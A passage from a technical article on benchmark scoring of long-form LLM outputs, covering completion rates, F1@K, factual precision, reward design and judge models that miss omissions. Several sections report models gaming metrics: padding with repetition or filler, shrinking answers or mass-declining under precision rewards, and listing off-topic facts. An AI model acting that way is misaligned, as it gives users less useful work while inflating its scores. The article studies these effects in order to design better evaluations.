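which simplifies to p > X/(M + N), or half the current F1. If F1 stands at 60%, an item with a 40% chance of being right is worth adding and one with a 20% chance isn't. If the scorer also includes extras in the denominator, unrequested rows lower F1 too. For open-ended answers with no fixed N, a variant called F1@K uses a chosen number of facts, K, in its place.

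### A minimum completion threshold

A benchmark can publish a quality score only for models whose completion rate reaches a set level, such as 80%, instead of combining quality and completion rate in one score. With an 80% threshold, a published per-output accuracy (X/M) is at most 1.25 times the end-to-end accuracy (X/N), because X/M is X/N divided by the completion rate.

The level has to be fixed before the run. In a VOLTBench task that asked for 100 chapters of at least 200 words each, He and colleagues left Claude-3.5-Sonnet out of the quality comparison because its stories averaged only 176 words. The judge model had given it a quality score of 88.7%, the second highest of the nine models. Leaving it out was sensible, but they kept Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose stories averaged 142 words. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of expert writing tasks such as summarising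 legal cases, left out the Gemini 2.5 models altogether because they often returned nothing. That avoids a misleading score, but publishing the rate of empty answers would have been more informative.

A threshold can also apply to each response. Responses that fail it still need a score, which can be zero. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) examined the KILT benchmark, which works this way. Systems had to find a relevant Wikipedia article and write a paragraph answering a question. KILT measured the answer with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words the answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the system's top article was wrong, the answer scored zero.

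When responses that fail count as zero, the average score equals the share of responses that pass times the average score among those that pass. Krishna and colleagues' own system found the right article for 10.7% of questions and had a ROUGE-L of 23.2. The product is 2.5, close to its official score of 2.4. A drawback of such a strict rule is that it hides differences among responses that fail. BART, a model that looked up no articles, had a ROUGE-L of 20.6 but an official score of 0.0.

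The other option is to leave failed responses out, which brings back the original problem. If a model passes the threshold on two tasks out of ten and averages 90% on those two, its score is 18% when failures count as zero and 90% when they are left out. LongGenBench's column of output lengths covers only attempts that completed at least 80% of the task. At 32K, the model LongWriter has the longest listed output, 19,925 words, but its average completion rate was 34.5%, so a reader could easily mistake that length for its typical output.

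### The formulas side by side

The table applies each formula to three hypothetical answers to a request for 100 items. The short answer has 40 items, 38 of them right. The full answer has 100 items, 50 of them right. The padded answer is the short one with 60 filler items added, which the scorer counts as produced and wrong.

| Score | Short | Full | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-output accuracy, X/M | 95.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
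| X/M × brevity penalty | 21.2% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Mean of X/M and M/N | 67.5% | 75.0% | 69.0% |
| Mean of X/M and the LongBench-Write length score | 60.0% | 75.0% | 69.0% |
| End-to-end accuracy, X/N | 38.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| X/N × M/N, as in wAvg | 15.2% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| F1 | 54.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| X/M, only if M/N is at least 80% | No score | 50.0% | 38.0% |

F1, like per-output accuracy, ranks the short answer above the full one. Whether that is a mistake depends on the user. The full answer has 12 more correct items but 48 more wrong ones. Someone who has to find and remove the errors might well prefer the short answer, while someone with a reliable automatic check, such as a test for each function, would want the full one.

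The brevity penalty and the wAvg formula overcorrect. The user received 38 correct items, but these formulas give the short answer 21.2% and 15.2%.

### Padding

The last column shows the opposite failure. Adding 60 worthless items to the short answer raises its score under the brevity penalty, both means, and the wAvg formula, and gets it past the threshold. X/N stays the same, and only F1 and per-output accuracy fall.

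The incentive to pad is strongest for prose, where length is much easier to measure than quality. Suppose an answer on LongBench-Write has half the requested words. Repeating the whole answer once would raise the length score from 50 to 100, and the final score by 25 points if the quality score stayed the same. The judge would have to lower the quality score by 50 points to cancel the gain.

Models produce this kind of text whether or not a score encourages it. Wu and colleagues found significant repetition in about 45% of long outputs on LongGenBench. Of the nine models in VOLTBench's 100-chapter task, LongWriter-8B wrote by far the longest stories, averaging 6,320 words, and had the lowest quality score, 66.7%. It often pads its output with meaningless repetition, according to He and colleagues. Judge models can also give longer answers higher scores just for being longer, so using a judge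 may not offset the effect.

Krishna and colleagues showed that ROUGE-L can score both short and padded answers too highly. They copied each question five times and submitted the result as the answer. On the validation questions this scored 20.0, higher than two real systems (16.1 and 18.5), though on the test questions it beat only one of them. They also cut their own system's answers to the first tenth, about 18 tokens, and the score fell only from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth until it matched the original length raised the score slightly, to 18.2.

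A model can pad a report without repeating itself, by filling every section with plausible material that is wrong or beside the point. ExpertLongBench has a checklist of required content for each of its 11 tasks. Ruan and colleagues measured coverage, the share of checklist items an answer addresses, whether or not it gets them right. They compared this with an F1 score based on what experts had written for each item. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, addressed over 67% of the items, but the best average F1 was 26.8%. On most tasks, coverage had a weak positive correlation with F1.

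On one task, summarising companies' environmental, social and governance reports, models with higher coverage tended to have a lower F1. Ruan and colleagues suggest that models can use the reports' layout to find which topics to cover, but the reports contain so much that models fail to pick out the details that matter most to the people who use them. The reports average about 69,000 tokens and the expert summaries 280. F1 includes recall, so useful extra coverage should have raised it. But the result rests on 11 models. Two of them could read only 32,000 tokens at a time, which probably lowered their F1 for reasons unrelated to padding.

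Before scoring, the counting rules for duplicates, placeholders and empty headings remove the crudest padding, and a check for repeated phrases can flag looping prose. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write to a requested length. Their reward depended only on the word count, so they discarded highly repetitive outputs during training. They also reported LongBench-Write's length and quality scores separately instead of averaging them.

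### Which score to use

End-to-end accuracy suits tasks with a known list of items where the user needs as many correct ones as possible and can spot or tolerate the wrong ones. F1 is better when wrong or surplus items are a serious problem, as in a database that someone would have to clean by hand. A threshold suits work that is useless unless nearly complete, provided the benchmark also publishes how many responses passed. For prose with a target length, length and quality scores are clearer when reported separately. If a leaderboard needs one number, multiplying the two is safer than averaging them, but the result still needs a check for padding. The brevity penalty makes most sense in its original setting, where reference texts exist and precision already penalises surplus words. There is little reason to use an arithmetic mean, or to multiply by completion twice without saying so.

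Very different answers can get the same score, whichever formula a benchmark uses. If the task asks for 100 items, an F1 of 50% could mean 50 correct items out of 100 produced, or 35 correct out of 40. A reader who has a response's per-output accuracy and completion rate can calculate every score in the comparison table, but can't recover those two numbers from any one score.

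## Open-ended answers: measuring completeness without a full list of facts

A request such as "write a biography of Marie Curie" has no N, because there is no clear limit to the number of true things one could write about her, and two good biographies may overlap only in part. A scorer can still count the claims in an answer (M) and check how many are true (X), but can't calculate the completion rate, M/N, or end-to-end accuracy, X/N. Early benchmarks for open-ended answers reported X/M alone, and later ones used an estimate in place of N.

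### Factual precision

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested models on biographies of 183 people and introduced a widely used method for measuring factual precision, which has four steps.

1. Ask the model for a biography, and set aside any answer that declines the request.
2. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each.
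3. Check each fact against Wikipedia.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total for each answer, then average over the answers.

Splitting the text matters because one sentence often mixes true and false information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. At first, people checked the facts for about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then built an automatic version of the check.

Leaving non-answers out of the score favours models that decline often. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Multiplying each score by the share of requests answered counts the non-answers as zero. This lowers the scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead falls from about 16 points to about 8.

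FActScore doesn't penalise short answers either. Two models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%. Alpaca averaged 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46, so a reader got roughly 7 correct facts from Alpaca and 18 from Vicuna. Min and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts beside the score. *It's All Training* (2026), a report on training models with synthetic data, publishes the average number of facts.

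The FActScore software also has a length penalty. According to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, the penalty lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, a threshold users can change. Most of the models tested in 2023 averaged well over ten facts, so the default threshold affects only very short answers.

Even a long list of correct facts can leave out the important ones. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but omits how she regained her place and became queen.

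### F1@K

SAFE, a method from 2024 that checks claims with Google Search, introduced a form of recall that needs no list of facts. The evaluator chooses K, the number of correct claims that a full answer should contain. If an answer has M claims and S of them are supported, then

- precision is S/M
- recall is min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, or zero if S is zero.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted this formula for their own method, which extracts only claims that a search could confirm and skips opinions and advice. (The definition of S printed in their paper also divides by the number of claims, presumably by mistake, since the text describes S as a count.)

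The table shows four answers scored with K = 50.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 120 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The two-claim answer has perfect precision but almost no recall. The last two answers tie because recall stops rising once an answer has K correct claims, even though one has twice as many as the other.

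The incentive to add claims also changes at K. With fewer than K supported claims, F1@K behaves like ordinary F1 with K in place of N, so an extra claim is worth adding if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the second answer in the table, that threshold is 40%. Once an answer has K supported claims, only precision can change, so an extra claim helps only if its chance of being right is higher than the current precision, for example above 80% when precision is 80%.

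In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality. Their version of one method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to three. The retrained model had the highest precision of the six models, 37.4% against 35.1% for the original, but its F1@K was 0.04 against 0.37.

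Many of these tiny answers contained no claims, so their precision was 0/0. On a second set of questions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when such answers counted as zero and 78.1% when the average left them out, so only about 13% of its answers contained a claim (10.1/78.1). Leaving out the other 87% would have given FAITH the highest precision on this set too.

F1@K doesn't fix the problem with the biography of Mary I, because any K supported claims give full recall, however trivial they are. Repeated claims count too. Amatya and colleagues found a case where two near-identical statements that a woman was a community leader were counted as two supported claims.

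The number of claims also depends on how the software splits the text. Song and colleagues show that SAFE turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

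The evidence used to check the claims affects the score even more. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search fails to confirm it. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Scores from different checking methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same text.

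### Who sets K

For each dataset, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' responses. This gave 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact (prompts that call for several paragraphs) and 11 for ShareGPT (ordinary chatbot conversations). Because K is a median, about half the responses have K claims or fewer, and these can reach full recall only if they have exactly K claims and every claim is right. K therefore measures how much models typically write, which may be more or less than a reader needs.

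K also changes with the set of tested models. Amatya and colleagues took values of K from five sets of models and scored the same biographies with each value.

| Models used to set K | K | F1@K, untrained model | F1@K, FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.164 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.049 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.034 |

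Adding several models that answer in a word or two lowers the median and raises every model's score. The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every K, so K mainly affects comparisons between papers. But small differences between models can also depend on K. One trained model had a significant lead over the untrained one at K = 20 but not at K = 23. Amatya and colleagues fixed K at 20 for biographies so that adding a model would not change the other models' scores.

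A fixed K is still a choice, and papers using LongFact have chosen at least three values. Song and colleagues used 32, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used 64. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100 and adds an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible. An answer with 32 supported claims has a recall of 100%, 50% or 32%, depending on the paper.

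A high K penalises concise answers. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The earlier one averaged 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0, while the later one averaged fewer than nine and scored 43.5, a drop they attribute to lower recall. They also say it is debatable whether longer responses are always better, and a reader with a simple question may prefer the shorter one. K makes most sense when the prompt says how much detail the user wants.

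In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall could exceed 1, but VeriScore's formula caps it. Reporting the count avoids a hidden assumption about length, and anyone who has M and S for each response can calculate F1@K for any K. But the count doesn't show whether 30 supported claims are enough.

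### Supplied facts and checklists

An evaluator can avoid guessing K by giving the model the facts to include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark of eight writing tasks. Its main biography task supplies an average of about 50 claims per person. Recall is the share of supplied claims that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's claims that match a supplied one.

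Six of the tasks require every supplied claim and nothing else, and the benchmark scores them with F1. No model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got more than 30% of these answers exactly right. The other two tasks, including news summarisation, require only the relevant claims. They allow omissions, so the benchmark scores only precision, and a summary consisting of one faithful claim would get 100%. Supplying the facts makes N exact, but it tests whether a model can use the information it is given, rather than what it knows or can find.

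When a model must supply the facts itself, an evaluator can write a checklist of what a good answer contains. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Human annotators verified each checklist, and every check has one of three levels of importance, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

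GAMUT sets a minimum number of items for open-ended lists. If seven dishes would be good answers to a question, one check of the highest importance requires at least two of them, and seven less important checks each give credit for one dish. The minimum plays the same role as K, but people set it for each question, so it doesn't depend on what the tested models wrote. Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the score.

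The scoring separates omissions from errors. An answer earns 1 for each check it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets, 0 for each it leaves out and −2 for each it contradicts. The score is the total divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. With ten equally important checks, an answer that meets six and misses four scores 0.6, while one that meets six and contradicts four scores (6 − 8)/(6 + 8), or about −0.14. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

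A checklist catches the omission in the Mary I biography, which factual precision and F1@K both miss. It is weaker on false claims, because it penalises them only if they contradict something on the list. An invented eighth dish would not lower the score. Evaluators who care about both omissions and false claims should report factual precision beside the checklist score.

### Longer answers are less precise

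Factual precision also tends to fall as answers get longer, so it favours short answers even when the model's underlying knowledge is the same. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by prompting the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people, changing only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

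These differences are small compared with the difference in content. If facts are spread evenly through the text, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many correct facts as a 100-word one. If its first 100 words are also as accurate as the shorter biography, the other 400 are about 89.5% accurate. Most readers who wanted a full biography would accept that, but a ranking by precision puts the 100-word version first.

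Min and colleagues had already found that facts later in a biography were less accurate. They suggested that this happens because models usually begin with widely known facts, such as a person's nationality, and because early mistakes may lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes.

- Error propagation: one mistake leads to others. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and vanished after that. They also put a false detail in the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after a true first sentence.
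- Long context: the model becomes less accurate as it has more text to take into account. New text was about as accurate however much came before it.
- Facts exhaustion: the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to details it is less sure of. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. A short answer therefore contains the facts the model is surest of, much as a selective classifier keeps only its most confident answers. Comparing two models' factual precision is fair only if their answers are similar in length or the evaluator asks both for the same number of words.

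### Precision as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is factual precision, the easiest way to raise it is to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that a model can get perfect precision by stating one correct fact, which is much easier than stating 50 without an error.

Their first experiment shows the effect without reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model on the one with the highest precision. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

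For reinforcement learning, they used a reward with up to three terms:

S/(M + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μR.

The first term is nearly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. In the table, the win rate is how often a different judge preferred the trained model's answers, so 50% means no change in overall quality.

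| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

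According to the paper's introduction, rewarding factuality alone made answers much shorter and less detailed, but in the second row supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 and the total number of claims fell by only about 12%. The "+ 1" in the first term may explain the difference. One correct claim earns 1/2 and 50 correct claims earn 50/51, so the reward still favours longer answers at the same precision, as Amatya and colleagues point out.

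The answers became less relevant instead. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding the relevance term brought it back above 50%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, describes the detail and relevance terms as ways to avoid overly short responses. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' results, the relevance term did more than the detail term to keep the answers useful.

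Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this reward for about a tenth as long. Precision rose by one to three points, but the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth. Asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him and described what garden designers do, which earned 0.93 on the precision term. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, too little to outweigh that score. Including it made no measurable difference in their runs, though longer training might have changed that.

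Li and colleagues used a two-part reward that directly encourages completeness. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and listed the supported ones in a checklist. One part of the reward depends on how many checklist facts an answer includes and how many it contradicts. The other is a truthfulness score, the average rating that a small trained model gives the answer's claims. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last three columns are for LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers based on Wikipedia, with K = 32.

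| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 50.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 56.8% |

The truthfulness reward has the best FActScore of the three, but it cut recall on LongWiki from 66.1% to 36.9%, or from about 21 supported claims per answer to 12, counting at most 32 per answer. Recall rose slightly on the LongFact and Factory benchmarks, yet a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% of the time on LongFact and 15.3% on Factory. The dual reward preserved recall, with somewhat lower precision than the truthfulness reward.

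Adding a reward for the number of claims is simpler and recovers much of the lost detail. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues started from a version of the model already trained on another model's answers. With FActScore as the main factual reward, recall on LongWiki fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. Adding the claim-count reward raised it to 61.6%, and the dual reward reached 66.3% with slightly higher precision. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already produce, so a model can get full marks for recall and still omit an important fact that the checklist lacks.

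FactAlign uses F1@100 to decide which answers to train on. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model, it wrote about as many claims per answer as the original model (45 against 46), and precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%. When they tried to repeat the training on a smaller model, without some of the original data, F1@100 fell, so the result may not come from the reward alone.

A reward can also lead a model to stop answering. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With those values, declining scores higher on average whenever an answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. On 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, the released model declined 93.0%, up from 10.2% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number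 of correct answers fell from nine to two.

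## Grading with a judge model that notices missing content

A program can count table rows or numbered floors, but grading prose usually takes a judge model. A judge that sees only the output can't compare it with the user's request, so its score misses omissions, just as per-output accuracy does. Including the request helps only if the judge factors the missing parts into its score, and some judge prompts include instructions to ignore them.

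### Three chapters out of 500

VOLTBench's prompt for grading stories is one of these. A judge model reads the request and the answer, then gives six ratings from 1 to 5: relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. These ratings produce the Unstructured Content Accuracy (UCA) score. He and colleagues tell the judge to be as strict as possible, but say it need not consider whether the answer meets the length requirements. The table shows four of the ten results for stories of 500 chapters.

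| Model | Mean chapters | Mean words | UCA | Rank on UCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1,018 | 94.7% | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.3 | 294 | 86.0% | 2 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 2.0 | 188 | 83.3% | 3 |
| GLoBo | 327.2 | 59,534 | 82.0% | 6 |

DeepSeek-R1 got the top score although it wrote only 0.6% of the chapters. GLoBo, which He and colleagues developed to make a model continue, wrote about 65% and came sixth.

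Each of the ten scores corresponds to a whole number of points out of 150, the maximum total for six ratings over five runs. If the benchmark calculates UCA from that total, DeepSeek-R1 lost only eight points. Even if it lost all eight on breadth and depth, three chapters of a 500-chapter novel still averaged 3.4 out of 5 on that criterion.

He and colleagues gave the instruction so that UCA would reflect only the quality of the content. That aim is sound, because a single number can't show whether a story is short or bad, but the score is safe to interpret only alongside the completion rate. VOLTBench reports the mean chapter count and length in the same row as UCA, so readers can see how much DeepSeek-R1 left out, but a leaderboard that copied only the UCA column would rank the model first.

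The instruction doesn't always favour short answers. When the task was a 20,000-word novel with no set chapters, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24,068 words and scored 94.3%. GPT-4o mini averaged 447 words, about 2% of the requested length, and still scored 82.7%.

Another way to keep the two apart is to rate instruction-following separately. In a study by He and colleagues, three people rated 100 long outputs out of 10 for fluency, coherence and adherence to instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GLoBo on coherence (8.7 to 8.2) but lower on adherence (7.5 to 8.4).

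### Rejecting answers that avoid the request

A benchmark can also have a judge reject inadequate answers before they earn any credit. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests that each test whether a model's answer sticks to a supplied document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

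Under that rule, saying very little is safe. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports the reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

The benchmark therefore adds an eligibility check. A judge model lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, and ranks them by importance. It then checks the answer against each instruction, with a baseline answer for comparison, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each do this. If all three report major issues, the answer is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, so it stays in the denominator.

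The check had a small effect on the scores of the nine models tested. Jacovi and colleagues report a reduction of 1% to 5%, and the averages in their tables fall by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Only the top two models changed places. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental by 85.8% to 85.6% before the check and trailed it by 82.9% to 83.6% afterwards. Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error.

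Either few answers were evasive or the judges missed many that were. On a test set of 450 labelled responses, each judge agreed with the labels 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that 300 of the 450 belonged to one class, so assigning that label to every response would have been right 67% of the time. The larger class is presumably the eligible responses, since the judges disqualified few answers on the leaderboard. In that case, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Because all three judges must agree to disqualify a response, together they would catch at most 19% of ineligible responses, the share the least sensitive judge catches alone. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding.

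*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark that keeps the same prompts but updates the judge models. A model's scores on the two versions can therefore differ even if its answers are the same.

The eligibility check gives only one verdict per answer. It can reject a reply that avoids the question, but an answer that covers 60 of the 100 requested floors might pass with a minor issue and then score as well as a complete one.

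### Whether judges can see omissions

Asking a judge to look for missing content assumes that the judge can find it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this by removing about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes on GitHub. Models saw the original and shortened versions together and had to say which lines were missing, a task that a simple program could solve. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged an F1 of 71.2%. It scored 87.3% on poems and 95.4% on numbers, but only 30.9% on code. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

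Added text was much easier to find than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted text from a Harry Potter dataset, three models scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On omissions, the same three scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant parts of its input, because missing text leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the three models' average F1 by 16 to 22 points, which supports this explanation, although a placeholder also shows the model where to look. A benchmark can't add placeholders to real answers, because it would have to already know where the gaps are.

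Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. A judge may therefore notice that half a table is gone but overlook two dropped rows.

The models in AbsenceBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at comparing two texts line by line. But a judge rarely has a complete answer to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies that harder case, using notes that AI systems write for doctors. Its evaluation has 495 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing a single error. In 293 pairs the copy lacks a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it has an added or altered one. The judge reads a transcript of the consultation and scores the note.

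Across eight judge designs, the judge scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%. When the judge saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how often the judge flagged notes, but did not make the flags useful.

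Changing the task helped more. The question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check, so Fox and colleagues had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A multi-step version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound ones. A single prompt covering both steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from giving a separate verdict on each.

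The list can have gaps too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied models that write and review answer keys. Reviewing models caught planted extra entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Models were also better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the list. On one task with a known right answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored an F1 of 0.77 for judging items and 0.48 for listing them. When the models wrote the rule as a program instead, F1 was about 0.99.

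Those tests allowed one attempt and no reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on the task with a simple rule. But a short program can write a numbered list of floors or chapters without error, so a model isn't needed for that.

### When judges give long answers too much credit

The opposite error is to reward an answer for being long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with human experts on research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other outputs. These averaged about 9,250 tokens, compared with under 500 in earlier tests of judge models. Across 32 combinations of judge model and prompt, the average accuracy was 56.4% and the best was 67.4%, while guessing which of two answers is better would give 50%.

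One answer of about 12,000 tokens covered several chemistry programs at length but gave only a few sentences to the user's problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Another answer, of about 14,000 tokens, mostly described the wrong software feature and got 8.85 from the judge and 5.37 from people. These cases show how broad coverage can mislead a judge, but two cases can't establish how often it does. Judging accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three of the six datasets, but not on the others.

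Giving the judge more information had mixed results. Reference answers raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%, but most of the gain came from a dataset where the judge only had to compare a final answer with the correct one. On the other datasets with references, accuracy rose from about 52% to 54%. A list of criteria raised accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews.

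When a judge compares pairs of answers, benchmarks often correct for length bias by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the models being compared and the difference in length. They then estimate how often each model would win if the lengths were equal. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B 73% of the time, or log-odds of 1.0, and the difference in length accounts for 0.8 of that. Removing the length effect leaves log-odds of 0.2, or a win rate of 55%.

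This correction suits ordinary chat, where users rarely ask for a particular length, but it can do harm when the prompt sets the number of items. If model A writes all 100 floors and model B writes 40, A's answer is longer because it is more complete, and the correction would remove a difference that matters to the user. A better comparison would judge only the floors that both models wrote and report completion separately.

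### Building and testing a judge

These results suggest giving the judge as little responsibility for finding gaps as possible.

1. Count completeness by program wherever the items have keys, such as floor numbers or dates. The judge then needs to assess only the content of items that exist.

2. Give the judge the full list of requested items. Take it from the prompt or generate it with a program. If the prompt has no explicit list, write down the required points before any model answers, and have a person check them. *Beyond Omission* (2026), a comparison of answers in Bengali and English, derives such points from each prompt. It marks a point as critical if leaving it out would by itself create a material risk or defeat the task.

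3. Ask for a separate verdict on each item: correct, wrong or missing. For items that are present, have the judge quote the relevant passage, so that a program can confirm that the passage is in the answer. The program should also add up the verdicts. Wrong and missing need different labels because counting omissions alone can hide a problem. In *Beyond Omission*, the main omission measure showed no difference between the languages, but coverage and success were clearly lower in Bengali for two of the three models.

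4. Split long answers into sections if necessary. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that some judges failed to return a score because the answer, references and criteria together exceeded their input limit.

5. Test the judge on deliberately shortened copies of good answers before using it.

The shortened-copy test uses complete answers that people have checked, with several altered copies of each. Some copies stop early, at 90%, 50% and 10% of the items. Others lose scattered items, or jump from an early chapter to the last one. Copies with wrong items instead of missing ones show whether the judge is worse at catching omissions than errors, and copies padded with filler show whether it gives longer answers higher scores.

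Each deletion needs checking, because the same fact may appear elsewhere. In Fox and colleagues' study, 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed verification, mostly because the fact was still present or the note no longer read naturally. Deleting a numbered floor is easier, but a later floor may still refer to it.

The test should record two error rates: the share of deleted items that the judge overlooks, and the share of remaining items that it wrongly reports as missing. Suppose these are 20% and 2%. If the true completion rate is c, the judge will report

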